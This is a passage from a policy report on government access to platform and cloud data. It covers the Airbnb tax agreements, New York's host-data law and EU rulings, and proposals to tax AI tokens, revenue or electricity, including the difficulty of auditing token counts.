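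Under these terms, an auditor might learn that one listing earned $1,200 from 12 nights in March and that Airbnb collected $120 at a rate of 10 percent. The auditor could check the multiplication, but would not have the address needed to confirm that the home was inside the city limits, or the name needed to ask the host how many nights guests had stayed. The auditor would also have no obvious way to notice if Airbnb left a listing out of the file. Ken Burton, the tax collector of Manatee County in Florida, said his office could not accept such an arrangement. He compared it to a tax software company offering to pay its customers' income tax without telling the IRS who they were.

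Airbnb told Fortune that it pays its taxes. In a policy paper, Airbnb (2017) said it had collected and remitted nearly $250 million worldwide, partly in places that previously had no system for platforms to do this. Wilking's finding that hotel tax receipts rose after the agreements also suggests that governments received substantial money. But this doesn't answer the complaint that officials couldn't verify the amounts. In a statement published by AHLA, Bucks acknowledged that there was no evidence of tax abuse and argued that only a thorough audit could settle the question.

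In June 2019 Bucks estimated that the secrecy had cost federal, state and local governments $1.64 billion in 2018 (AHLA, *Airbnb’s “Voluntary” Tax Payments are Uncertain, Illusory and Unreliable*). In a typical state, Airbnb's payments were about $1 million more than the sales and lodging taxes that Bucks thought the state had lost because of Airbnb's growth. The losses came instead from income tax ($10.8 million) and property tax ($22.6 million). Many states tax commercial property more heavily than homes, and assessors who didn't know that a house had become a full-time rental kept charging the lower rate.

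These estimates are weak evidence against the agreements. Much of the income tax loss reflects the $20,000 threshold for Form 1099-K, which applied with or without an agreement. The property tax figure assumes that assessors would have reclassified the homes if they had known about them. Still, Bucks identified a real problem with anonymous data. Governments have little need for a host's name to collect hotel tax that Airbnb already pays, but an income tax office or a property assessor may need it.

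Airbnb could also cancel a tax agreement on 30 to 90 days' notice. Bucks's *Airbnb's Tax Agreements Are Obsolete* argued that states no longer needed such agreements once the *Wayfair* decision let them require platforms to collect. A legislature that imposes the duty can also set the audit rights, instead of negotiating them with the company it wants to audit. A government that invited API providers to collect a token tax voluntarily would give up that advantage.

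### New York City's demand for every host's records

New York City asked for far more data than the tax agencies had accepted, and it wanted the data to find illegal rentals. State law prohibits renting out most apartments for less than 30 days unless a permanent resident is staying there. In 2018, the city passed a law requiring platforms to report every short-term rental each month, including the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights, and the money received. For each missing or inaccurate listing, a platform could owe $1,500 or a year's fees from that listing, whichever was greater.

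Airbnb and its rival HomeAway sued, and Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, suspended the law before it took effect (*Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, 2019). In this preliminary ruling, he found that the platforms would probably win under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government.

The city argued that the platforms had no privacy interest in the data because most of it was about hosts. Engelmayer rejected this, relying on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, a 2015 Supreme Court case about hotel guest registers. A business has its own interest in keeping customer records private, since rivals could exploit them and customers may leave if it discloses them. Airbnb's privacy policy warned hosts that it might give their data to the authorities, but this did not waive Airbnb's own rights. Data Protection Report (2019) points out that the ruling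 protected the companies' privacy rights rather than their users'.

Engelmayer next considered whether the demand was reasonable. A government agency can often obtain business records with an administrative subpoena, a written demand that doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. The subpoena must be specific, relevant and limited in scope. New York's law covered every listing, whether or not anyone suspected a violation, and had no end date. It would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings in 2016. The city had sent the two platforms only 15 targeted subpoenas, so Engelmayer was not convinced that narrower requests were impractical.

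The law also gave platforms no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced penalties for refusing it. The Supreme Court had struck down the Los Angeles hotel law for that reason.

Engelmayer warned that, by the city's reasoning, it could also demand records of every restaurant payment from credit card companies to look for unreported income. Form 1099-K has a similar aim but is much less intrusive, because it gives the IRS a business's total card receipts rather than a record of each meal. Engelmayer did not say how much the data would have to be summarised before a government could acceptably require regular reports on every customer.

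The city eventually got a narrower version of what it wanted. The New York City Mayor's Office's *City of New York and Airbnb Reach Settlement Agreement* describes a deal announced in June 2020, under which platforms would report every three months instead of monthly. They would leave out homes booked for fewer than five nights in the quarter and rooms for one or two guests. The city would still receive hosts' names and addresses, but instead of bank account numbers it would get codes that could show when several listings paid into the same account. The revised law took effect in January 2021. Airbnb had agreed to drop its lawsuit, so the court never decided in that case whether the narrower demand was constitutional.

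### What European courts allowed

In the European Union, Airbnb lost most of its challenges to similar duties. The Brussels region required platforms to give its tax authority details of tourist stays on request, and asked Airbnb for records from 2017. Airbnb argued that this violated EU rules on electronic commerce and on the freedom to provide services across borders. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments in *Judgment in Case C-674/20 Airbnb Ireland* (2022). It held that the electronic commerce directive did not apply, because the directive excludes taxation and the duty was an inseparable part of a tax law. It also found that the duty did not discriminate against foreign intermediaries, because it covered all rental intermediaries wherever they were based. Airbnb might have to supply more data than others, but only because it handled more bookings.

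Later that year the court ruled on an Italian law that gave platforms three duties, described in its *Short-term property rentals* (2022). Platforms had to report rental contracts, withhold 21 percent of the rent when the owner had chosen a special tax rate, and appoint a tax representative in Italy if they had no permanent establishment there. The court upheld reporting and withholding because they applied equally to Italian and foreign intermediaries. It rejected the third duty because it applied only to foreign companies and made them pay for a representative however little tax they collected. Italy also already received information about the taxpayers, which made it easier to supervise collection without a representative.

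An EU country could probably defend a duty on API providers to report sales or withhold a token tax, provided the duty applied equally to domestic and foreign companies. A national rule that made them report dangerous customers would be harder to defend, because it could not rely on the exemption for tax law. The two Airbnb rulings also concerned trade between member states rather than hosts' privacy. EU data protection law separately limits what personal data a government may collect and how it may use that data.

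### Three layers of cloud data

Cloud and API providers hold three kinds of data that differ in how much they reveal and how well law and technology protect them.

| Data | Examples | Main legal protection in the US | Main technical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Customer's name, payment details, hours or tokens charged | Limits on disclosure without consent or legal process; the provider's own Fourth Amendment rights | Little, because the provider needs the records to charge customers |
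| Resource-use records | Number of chips in use, power draw, timing of jobs | Similar, though courts might protect very detailed logs more strongly | Limited, because the provider uses them to run the service |
| Customer content | Prompts, answers, training data, model files | The customer's Fourth Amendment rights, which usually require a warrant | Encryption, confidential computing, no-retention contracts |

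The technical protections are strongest for content. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, describes what Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud customers. All three can encrypt stored data, and customers can keep the keys so that the provider cannot read it. A computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, but confidential computing does this inside isolated hardware that the provider cannot see into. The provider still knows how long the customer rented the machine, so it can bill for those hours and report them.

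An API provider's model has to process the prompt, so some business customers want a no-retention contract, under which the provider deletes prompts and answers after delivering the service. The provider can still keep the token count and the invoice. The contract cannot override a valid court order, but the provider cannot hand over text it has deleted. Similarly, Google moved users' location records from its own servers to their devices in 2025, and it says it can no longer answer police requests for them.

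Those location records led to the most important recent American ruling on data that companies hold, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to location records that police had obtained from Google while investigating a robbery. Under that doctrine, which the Court developed in 1970s cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The location records revealed far more than a cheque or a phone number, and people did not really choose to share them, because ordinary phone use produces them. The Court compared them to emails and documents, which people regard as their own even when a company stores them.

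By that reasoning, an invoice for 50 million tokens is closer to a bank record, while a chatbot conversation is closer to an email. But *Chatrie* did not involve chatbots, and some courts have been less protective of privacy. Prompts can look a lot like searches, and Fallon, a lawyer who wrote about *Chatrie*, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had earlier found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

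Resource-use records are also hard to classify, because how much they reveal depends on how detailed they are. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals little about anyone, but a minute-by-minute log of one person's chatbot use could show when they sleep, work or travel, even if it includes none of the conversation text.

### Lu's case against compelled monitoring

Lu argues that the US government could probably require compute providers to report objective measures of use, but would face constitutional problems if it made them inspect customers' data. Part of Lu's concern comes from the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, which covered training runs for models that could aid cyberattacks but did not explain how a cloud company would know what a model could do.

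The Fourth Amendment restricts governments rather than private companies, but a company that searches on the government's behalf can become its agent. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse, which federal law requires online services to report when they find them but does not require them to search for. Several appeals courts have held that services that search voluntarily are not government agents. On this reasoning, a rule requiring providers to report training runs they already know about would probably not make them government agents. A rule requiring them to examine training data would be different, because there is no public sign that the major providers do this for their own purposes.

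Lu also argues that encryption strengthens a customer's claim to privacy, much as locking a briefcase does. Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, had argued against this view in 2001. He compared encryption to writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from trying to translate it. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, may make this dispute less important. The court protected the location records even though Google could read them, so cloud customers might have a strong claim even without encryption.

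Lu's second argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people or companies to speak. Courts allow some compulsory business disclosures if they are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The number of chips a customer rented would probably qualify, but a provider's opinion on whether a customer's model could help hackers might not. Lu also argues that making a provider write software to break its own encryption would force it to express a message it rejects, since the software would contradict its promises to customers.

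This last claim is the least certain. Courts treat some computer code as speech, but they distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Apple raised the same argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts settled the issue. The Fourth Amendment gives customers stronger grounds to object to having their content inspected.

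Lu recommends limiting government requests to billing data and objective measures of use. For a tax set as a percentage of the price, this data would cover most of what an auditor needs, namely the sales, the rate and any exemptions. It is much less useful for safety, because a bill doesn't show what the customer used the chips for. Lu acknowledges this trade-off between collecting data easily and detecting danger.

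Collecting billing data also carries legal risk. Lu's analysis focuses on customers, who probably have little Fourth Amendment protection for records of what they bought. But the New York ruling recognised that the platform has a separate right. An API provider's list of customers and their spending is at least as valuable to competitors as Airbnb's list of hosts, so a law requiring the whole list every month could fail for the same reasons.

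The federal Stored Communications Act is another obstacle because it generally bars providers of remote computing services from giving customer records to a government without consent or legal process. Engelmayer thought Airbnb's claim under the Act looked weak because New York's law told platforms to obtain hosts' consent, which they could do through their terms of use. A state that wanted reports that name AI customers might have to include a similar consent requirement in its law, or Congress could write an exception into the Act.

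### Checking a return without copying the database

A tax authority can audit a provider without copying every customer record. It could require a monthly return showing total sales, exempt sales and tax due, and make the provider keep the underlying invoices for several years. Auditors could ask for particular invoices, and the provider could challenge the request before facing a penalty for refusing. *Patel* supports this design because the Supreme Court indicated that Los Angeles could inspect hotel registers by administrative subpoena. The Brussels law also required platforms to keep records and hand them over on request.

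Sampling makes such an audit practical. If a share p of invoices contains errors and an auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a provider's invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong invoice, even if the provider issued a million. An auditor who found an error would then look further to estimate the missing tax. But a sample drawn from the provider's own list would not include sales the provider left off that list. To find those, the auditor would have to start from outside evidence, such as bank deposits or customers' expense records.

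The auditor could also get customer data in stages, with names last. In the *Chatrie* investigation, Google first gave the police anonymous data on phones near the robbery, then more data on a shorter list, and finally three names. A provider could give auditors account data with codes in place of names, then identify only the customers whose data looked wrong. Airbnb's agreements gave officials only coded data, so they could not follow up. Releasing data in stages does not by itself make a demand lawful. The Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search and left a lower court to decide whether their warrant was valid.

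An independent inspector could examine records at the provider's offices and give the government only the conclusion, for example that the provider had underpaid by 2 percent. This would suit a provider whose customer list is commercially sensitive or includes defence agencies. The government would have to trust the inspector, so it should approve the appointment and be able to order a second inspection. The provider shouldn't be able to dismiss an inspector whose findings it dislikes. The constitutional limits on reading customer content would still apply, because an inspector who searched it on the government's orders would probably count as a government agent.

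Lu suggests that technology could eventually do part of this work. Chips might report how much computing a customer used and where, without revealing the data. Other tools might confirm that a customer had followed a rule without revealing anything else. These are still proposals, and an auditor can check invoices without them.

The law also has to specify who may use the data. Airbnb's agreements kept the data from other agencies altogether. New York's original law did not stop the city from sharing data with criminal investigators, and freedom of information requests might have exposed some of it to Airbnb's competitors. A statute could name the agencies that may use the data, list the permitted uses and set a deletion date. A city could then tell its property assessors which homes had become full-time rentals without giving the police the same records.

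## Can AI use be measured well enough to tax it?

Every tax needs a base, the quantity or value that the rate applies to, and an auditor has to be able to check it. Recent American proposals would tax the revenue from selling AI, the electricity that data centres use, or tokens. Auditors can check revenue against invoices and electricity against meter readings. Tokens are harder to check because the company that would owe the tax usually counts them.

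### What the proposals would tax

The most detailed proposal is H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two fellow Democrats introduced in August 2026 to fund a public jobs programme. It would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. According to the summary in PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, each company would owe either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of what it earns from AI services, including some dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent.

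The investor Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Digital Today reports that only commercial AI providers would pay it and that Cuban expects it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, which he said was not in his own economic interest. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes two other proposals, which target data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 would tax their electricity, and Senator Ron Wyden would tax their operators' gross receipts.

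| Proposal | Charge | Who would owe it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 (Casar) | The higher of 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Companies that develop, modify or sell access to large models | Introduced August 2026 |
| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Commercial AI providers | Suggestion |
| Amodei | 3% of revenue from model use | AI companies | Suggestion |
| H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres with over 1 megawatt of capacity | Introduced August 2026 |
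| Wyden | Share of gross receipts | Operators of US data centres | White paper, August 2026 |

None of these is law. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record, shows that the House referred H.R. 10044 to two committees, and PRIA lists no votes on it. Both House bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Republican support is limited. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Mike Rounds warns that taxing AI would push its development abroad, while Senator Josh Hawley calls the effort to tax AI companies "not bad".

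Although people describe H.R. 10044 as a token tax, most companies that sell AI at market prices would pay it on their revenue. A provider that sells $100 million of tokens would owe $2 million on the first measure and $3 million on the second, so it would pay $3 million. If V is the value of the tokens and R is revenue, the token measure takes over only when:

0.02 × V > 0.03 × R, or V > 1.5 × R

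That could happen when a company gives tokens away, sells them cheaply as part of a package or uses them in its own products. Suppose a company processes 10 trillion tokens a month for its own search engine. Under the token measure, officials have to put a price on those tokens even though nobody bought them. If outside customers pay $2 per million for similar tokens, the company's use is worth $20 million and the tax is $400,000. If officials decide that a model priced at 40 cents per million tokens is a fairer comparison, the tax falls to $80,000.

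Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher of two measures would stop companies from "gaming the system" by redefining a token, according to an excerpt in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Taxing tokens by value already gives some protection, because a company that made its tokens twice as long would sell half as many but could charge about twice as much for each. Under Cuban's fixed charge per token, the same change would halve the tax.

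### Taxes that cloud sellers already collect

Chicago taxes some AI use without counting tokens. Its lease tax covers the rental of goods and "nonpossessory computer leases", in which a customer pays to use a computer or software that the seller keeps. EY (2026) lists cloud software and cloud infrastructure among the taxed services. The city raised the rate from 9 to 11 percent in January 2025 and to 15 percent a year later, and sellers have to add the tax to Chicago customers' bills, as Lamachenka notes in *Chicago increases PPLTT rate to 15%, impacting SaaS and cloud providers*. A Chicago company with a taxable cloud bill of $10,000 now pays $1,500 in tax, five times what Amodei's 3 percent tax would add.

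Illinois Policy, which opposed the tax increase, lists ChatGPT and Amazon Web Services among the affected services in *Using Microsoft, Salesforce, ChatGPT will cost more under Johnson’s Cloud Tax*. It reports that the city expected the whole lease tax to raise $1.1 billion in 2026 at a proposed rate of 14 percent. That total includes rentals unrelated to computing, and it doesn't show how many cloud sellers comply. Still, the example shows that a city can base a tax on the cloud bill.

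Sellers also have to work out which rules apply. The Chicago Department of Finance issued a bulletin to answer questions about how the lease tax applied to remote computing. In 2016, the city introduced a lower rate for some cloud products and an exemption for certain small new businesses. State sales taxes are less uniform. *AI Tokens and Sales Tax* (Kranz, Nebergall and Hague, 2026) explains that one state might treat access to an AI model as software, and another as data processing or an information service. The classification depends on what the customer receives, whatever the seller calls it. If a customer buys $500 of prepaid credits that work for several services, the seller may not know how much tax is due until the customer spends them.

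Cloud companies already face these problems. In *No Need to Reboot*, Plowgian, Pepper and colleagues (2026) find that companies sell AI in fundamentally the same ways as other cloud services, and conclude that AI doesn't need radically new tax rules. They work for KPMG, an accounting firm that advises businesses on tax. They mostly discuss income tax, but their comparison also suggests that a state that already taxes cloud software could tax AI sales through the same returns.

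### A three-stage audit of token counts

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a conference paper that urges AI researchers to work on token taxes, gives the fullest plan for checking token counts. The paper proposes a percentage surcharge on the price of tokens, collected where the customer uses them. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to a $1 token purchase. The compute provider that hosts the model would check the AI company's token count, calculate the tax and report it to the government.

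First, the compute provider would compare the token count the AI company reports with the provider's own logs. This is called a black-box audit because the auditor can't see inside the model. Cloud companies normally log hardware use rather than tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would require them to collect token data while preserving privacy. They suggest secure hardware could eventually confirm the counts, but list this as a subject for research.

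If the outside check failed, the government would apply a norm based on average use of that type of model. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date, with separate norms for different languages. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request and a company handles 10 million requests. It would pay tax on 10 billion tokens. If its customers mostly ask for long reports, it might use 5,000 tokens per request, so it would owe tax on only a fifth of its use and would benefit from making its true count hard to verify.

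Irwin and colleagues take the idea of a token norm from Norway's taxation of oil. Norway sets a standard price for oil but still measures how much a company sells. A token norm would replace the measured quantity, which is a much bigger approximation.

If the standard rate also failed, the company would face a white-box audit, in which it would have to show outside auditors how its model generates text. Irwin and colleagues want to keep this as a last resort because companies guard this information as intellectual property. But they acknowledge that black-box audits and norm taxes are both "unsolved problems", so for now auditors would need inside access. They still rate token taxes "high" for auditability in their comparison of automation taxes, which seems generous if two of the three stages don't yet work.

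Much of this measurement may also be unnecessary for the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose. If the tax is 10 percent of the bill, an auditor needs to know the amount billed rather than the token count. Token counts are essential when the government charges a fixed amount per token, or when there is no bill because the service is free or the company uses its own model.

### Why token counts are hard to verify

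"How do you actually identify one token," the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Programs called tokenizers split text into tokens, and different companies' tokenizers split the same sentence differently. Even one tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split a word. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could bill for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way and can't tell how many tokens the model produced.

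Artola Velasco and colleagues show that charging by the character would remove this incentive, because splitting a word differently doesn't change its length. A government could tax characters for the same reason. Anyone with the text could count them. But the government would have to set different rates for different scripts, since Chinese uses far fewer characters than English to say the same thing.

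A tax per token would charge more for the same text in some languages than in others. The economist David Friedman points out that Mandarin can take two to three times as many tokens as English, and some less common languages 10 to 15 times as many, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on a document could be 50 cents in English and $5 to $7.50 in one of those less common languages. A tax set as a percentage of the price wouldn't fix this if customers pay by the token, because their bills would be higher too. But it would tax two providers equally if they charge the same price for the same document, even if they split it into different numbers of tokens.

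Legislators would also have to decide which tokens count. Providers often charge less for cached tokens, which are parts of a prompt that they have processed recently and can reuse. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a central system at the payments company PayPal that handles about 200 billion tokens a day. At 50 cents per million, a tax on all of them would come to about $36.5 million a year. But in PayPal's best cases, 96 percent of requests to the system's prompt cache can reuse something stored there, so exempting cached tokens could greatly reduce the bill.

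Before answering, many models write out a long chain of reasoning that the provider hides from the customer but charges for. A customer might receive a 200-token answer and a bill for 5,000 tokens, with no way to count the other 4,800. Researchers have tried to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the visible answer and other evidence. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three recent auditing methods and found that a dishonest provider could get around all of them, because the provider controls the evidence the auditor relies on.

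Token counts can be accurate but still misleading if providers make answers longer than necessary. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 services for signs of this padding and flagged seven. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove intent, since they couldn't see how the services worked. Padding costs customers money, but it wouldn't reduce a token tax, because the provider would count the extra tokens and owe tax on them.

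The company may also be selling a different model from the one it names. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten gateways, which are resellers that offer several companies' models through one connection. The researchers trained a program to recognise each model from its answers. It recognised 97 percent of answers as GPT-5's when they bought access directly from OpenAI, but only 13 percent when they bought it through one of the gateways. That gateway may have been using a cheaper model, although this kind of test can't prove it.

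Unofficial resellers look less reliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model connections from three of these services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Of the 17 services they found, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves, and four had closed before the researchers wrote up their results. A tax office would struggle to find such sellers, let alone audit their token counts. The check of the model's identity isn't fully reliable either. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

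A model's identity would matter for a standard rate per model or for the fair market value in H.R. 10044, but not for Cuban's charge, which is the same for every model. Even if the model is correctly labelled, an average for it could be badly wrong for a particular seller. When Lin and colleagues sent the same set of prompts to what each gateway sold as GPT-4o, the total length of the answers ranged from about 197,000 to 365,000 tokens.

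Their billing results were more encouraging. At eight of the ten gateways, the charge for GPT-4o matched the published price and the reported token use. The other two overcharged by 7.6 and 62.8 percent. The researchers could calculate the overcharges from the price list, the usage report and the final charge. A tax auditor with the same documents could check a revenue tax in the same way.

### What an auditor with inside access can prove

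White-box audits work much better, at least for some kinds of misreporting. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit based on the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor uses these to estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write a particular text. The auditor then sends the provider test prompts and compares each reported token count with the estimate.

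One high count could be chance, so the audit combines the results in a running score that starts at 1:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × excess tokens in the latest answer)

Here λ is a weight the auditor chooses. The auditor raises an alarm if a provider's score passes 20. An honest provider's excess averages zero, and its score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing 20. If λ is 0.1 and a provider overstates every answer by half a token, each answer multiplies the score by 1.05, and the score passes 20 after 62 answers. Real answers vary more, but in experiments with several open-weight models, the audit still detected dishonest counting within about 70 answers.

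This test would need changes before a tax office could use it. It is designed to detect providers that overstate tokens to overcharge customers, whereas a provider evading a token tax would understate them. More importantly, an auditor can use test prompts to check the token count for each answer, but not the total for the year. A provider could count every test answer correctly and still leave half its customers off its tax return. To catch that, the auditor would need invoices, bank records or customers' own logs.

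PayPal's system logs the use and price of each AI request by user or application, so PayPal could compare its own count with a provider's bill. Few customers are likely to keep records this detailed, but the largest customers probably account for a big share of sales, so an auditor could start with them.

### When the auditor has a stake in the result

The three-stage plan relies on the compute provider as an independent check on the AI company. But many of the largest cloud companies also own models, as Plowgian and colleagues note, so under this plan Google would audit itself. Irwin and colleagues anticipate the problem but say only that the same requirements would apply to the combined company.

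Separate companies can also share interests. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which also rents computing from them. If one of these cloud companies reported that its partner had underpaid tax, it would reduce the value of its investment and annoy a major customer.

They also compete with each other. Google could learn from detailed token records how fast Anthropic's sales were growing and which models its customers preferred. Anthropic would have good reason to object, even if it paid all its tax.

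A government could reduce these conflicts by having the cloud company supply only hardware records and letting public officials or an independent auditor check the tax. It could also fine the cloud company for false records, much as most states hold marketplaces liable for uncollected sales tax. For a company that hosts its own models, the auditor would need other outside evidence, such as its electricity use and its customers' payments.

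Common ownership affects revenue as well as token counts. A company could sell AI services worth $100 million to its own subsidiary for $10 million, cutting a 3 percent tax from $3 million to $300,000. H.R. 10044 tries to address this by including some related-party transactions and taxing tokens at fair market value. Tax authorities already judge prices between related companies for income tax, but disputes over those prices can be slow and expensive.

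### Whether to exempt business customers

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They follow the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who distinguish services for final users from investments that help businesses produce more (summarised in Bond Case Briefs' *The Future of Tax Policy*, 2026).

An exemption prevents the tax from accumulating over successive sales. Suppose an API provider sells $100 of tokens to the maker of a tutoring app, which sells the finished service to families for $150. Without it, a 3 percent tax would raise $3 on the first sale and $4.50 on the second, for a total of $7.50, or 5 percent of what the families pay.

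There are two ways to avoid this. The government could exempt the first sale and collect $4.50 from the app maker. Or it could copy VAT, in which businesses pay tax on their purchases and subtract it from the tax they owe on their sales:

| | Exempt business sales | VAT method |
|---|---|---|
| API provider pays | $0 | $3.00 |
| App maker pays | $4.50 | $4.50 − $3.00 = $1.50 |
| Total | $4.50 | $4.50 |
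| Total if the app maker disappears without paying | $0 | $3.00 |

The total tax is the same if everyone pays, but the VAT method is safer. It also gives the app maker a reason to demand an accurate invoice, because it needs one to claim its $3 back. If the API provider leaves the sale off its return, the app maker's claim reveals the omission.

An outright exemption would remove that check, although officials could still compare the provider's reported sales with the AI costs that app makers deduct for income tax. More importantly, the whole tax would then depend on sales to consumers, which are harder to check. VAT is also harder to check at the final sale, but by then the government has already collected part of the tax from businesses earlier in the supply chain.

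An exemption would also shift collection from a few API providers to many small app makers. Each would have to work out how much of its price was for AI. The tutoring app might charge $150 for lessons, videos and a chatbot, with no separate price for the chatbot. Customers would have a new reason to pose as businesses, so providers would need to check their status.

Under the VAT method, the government has to process refunds, which criminals can claim with false invoices. The United States has no national VAT, so it would have to build such a system for AI alone. H.R. 10044 uses the simpler method of taxing the companies that supply the models, including on sales to businesses, which results in some double taxation.

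### Tokens, computing, electricity or revenue

Cuban's fixed charge would weigh more heavily as token prices fell. At 50 cents per million tokens, it is 5 percent of a $10 price. If the price fell 13-fold, to about 77 cents, the charge would be 65 percent:

share of price = 0.50 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 65 percent

Friedman estimates that token prices have recently fallen about 200-fold a year. At that rate, the $10 price would fall to 5 cents in a year, and the tax would be ten times the price. This exaggerates the effect on a typical customer, because many people move to newer, more expensive models. The AI Daily Brief, which summarises Friedman's argument, describes token prices as rising. But a fixed charge would still be largest relative to price for the cheapest models.

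A tax on computation would instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Irwin and colleagues accept that FLOPs may be easier to audit than tokens, since cloud companies already record hardware use. They prefer tokens partly because a more efficient model would need fewer FLOPs for the same work. If a company halved the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens of website code, a FLOP tax would fall by half while a token tax would stay the same.

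That argument depends on the answer always taking 1,000 tokens. A better model might write the same website in 500 tokens, or use 5,000 hidden tokens to plan it first. Neither unit is a close measure of the finished website's value.

Electricity is easier to measure. At H.R. 10102's rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and owe $8.76 million. The tax would add little to the price of computing. If a rented AI chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, an hour's use would cost an extra 1.5 cents, or 0.75 percent of a $2 hourly rental. Salinas expects her tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. But the tax would apply equally to computing unrelated to AI, such as storing family photos, and it wouldn't reach data centres abroad that serve American customers.

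Cuban defends the token charge as a way to save energy, but an electricity tax would target energy use more directly. A short answer from a large model can use more electricity than a long answer from a small one, yet a token charge would tax the long answer more.

| Tax base | Best record | Effect of cheaper or more efficient AI | Main ways to reduce the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, fixed charge | API provider's count | Tax becomes a larger share of the price | Longer tokens, hidden use |
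| Computation | Compute provider's hardware logs | Tax per answer falls | More efficient models, underreported hardware |
| Electricity | Power meter | Tax per answer falls | More efficient chips, sites abroad |
| Revenue | Invoices and bank deposits | Tax falls with prices unless sales grow | Bundles, free services, low prices between related companies |

Revenue is probably the best base for paid services. Auditors know how to check it, and the rate stays the same when prices fall. It also answers one objection to Cuban's plan, from Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, who warned that a token tax would lead the government to build a system for tracking all AI use. A tax on revenue would need invoices but no record of what each customer asked or how many tokens the answer took.

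Many economists object to all four bases. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, quotes the Brookings study's warning that a tax on AI computing would resemble "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The objection applies to any tax on AI that businesses use to produce something else, because the tax discourages them from using a tool that may make them more productive. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, by the economist Albrecht, argues that a tax on AI computing does badly by the usual standards of public finance. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate, has called the same tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Johnson and the critics disagree less about the tax's effects than about whether slower automation would be good.

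Leddy reports that Tax Foundation researchers would instead tax the profits that AI produces, while the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants heavier taxes on investors' gains. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without raising enough to fix the national debt. A profits tax avoids slowing adoption because a company can first deduct the cost of the AI it uses.

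At present, though, a profits tax would collect little from some of the best-known AI companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A 3 percent revenue tax would take $300 million a year from a company with $10 billion in sales, even if it lost $2 billion. A revenue tax would bring in money sooner, but an unprofitable company would have to raise its prices or borrow more to pay it.

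Casar replies to the economists that AI use would grow as AI replaced workers, so the tax would raise the most money when displaced workers needed it. Corporate profits, he says, might have nothing to do with AI. His argument makes sense if job losses and AI sales rise together. But sales could also rise because AI helps people do their existing jobs, and revenue could fall during a price war even as companies laid off staff. H.R. 10044 partly addresses this by raising the tax rate when unemployment rises, whatever the cause.

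## Can providers tell who their customers are?

To obey a ban on serving a foreign military or a rival country's AI companies, a provider has to know who is behind each account. Banks have long had to identify their customers under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, and the main proposals for cloud computing are modeled on those rules.

### From bank accounts to computing accounts

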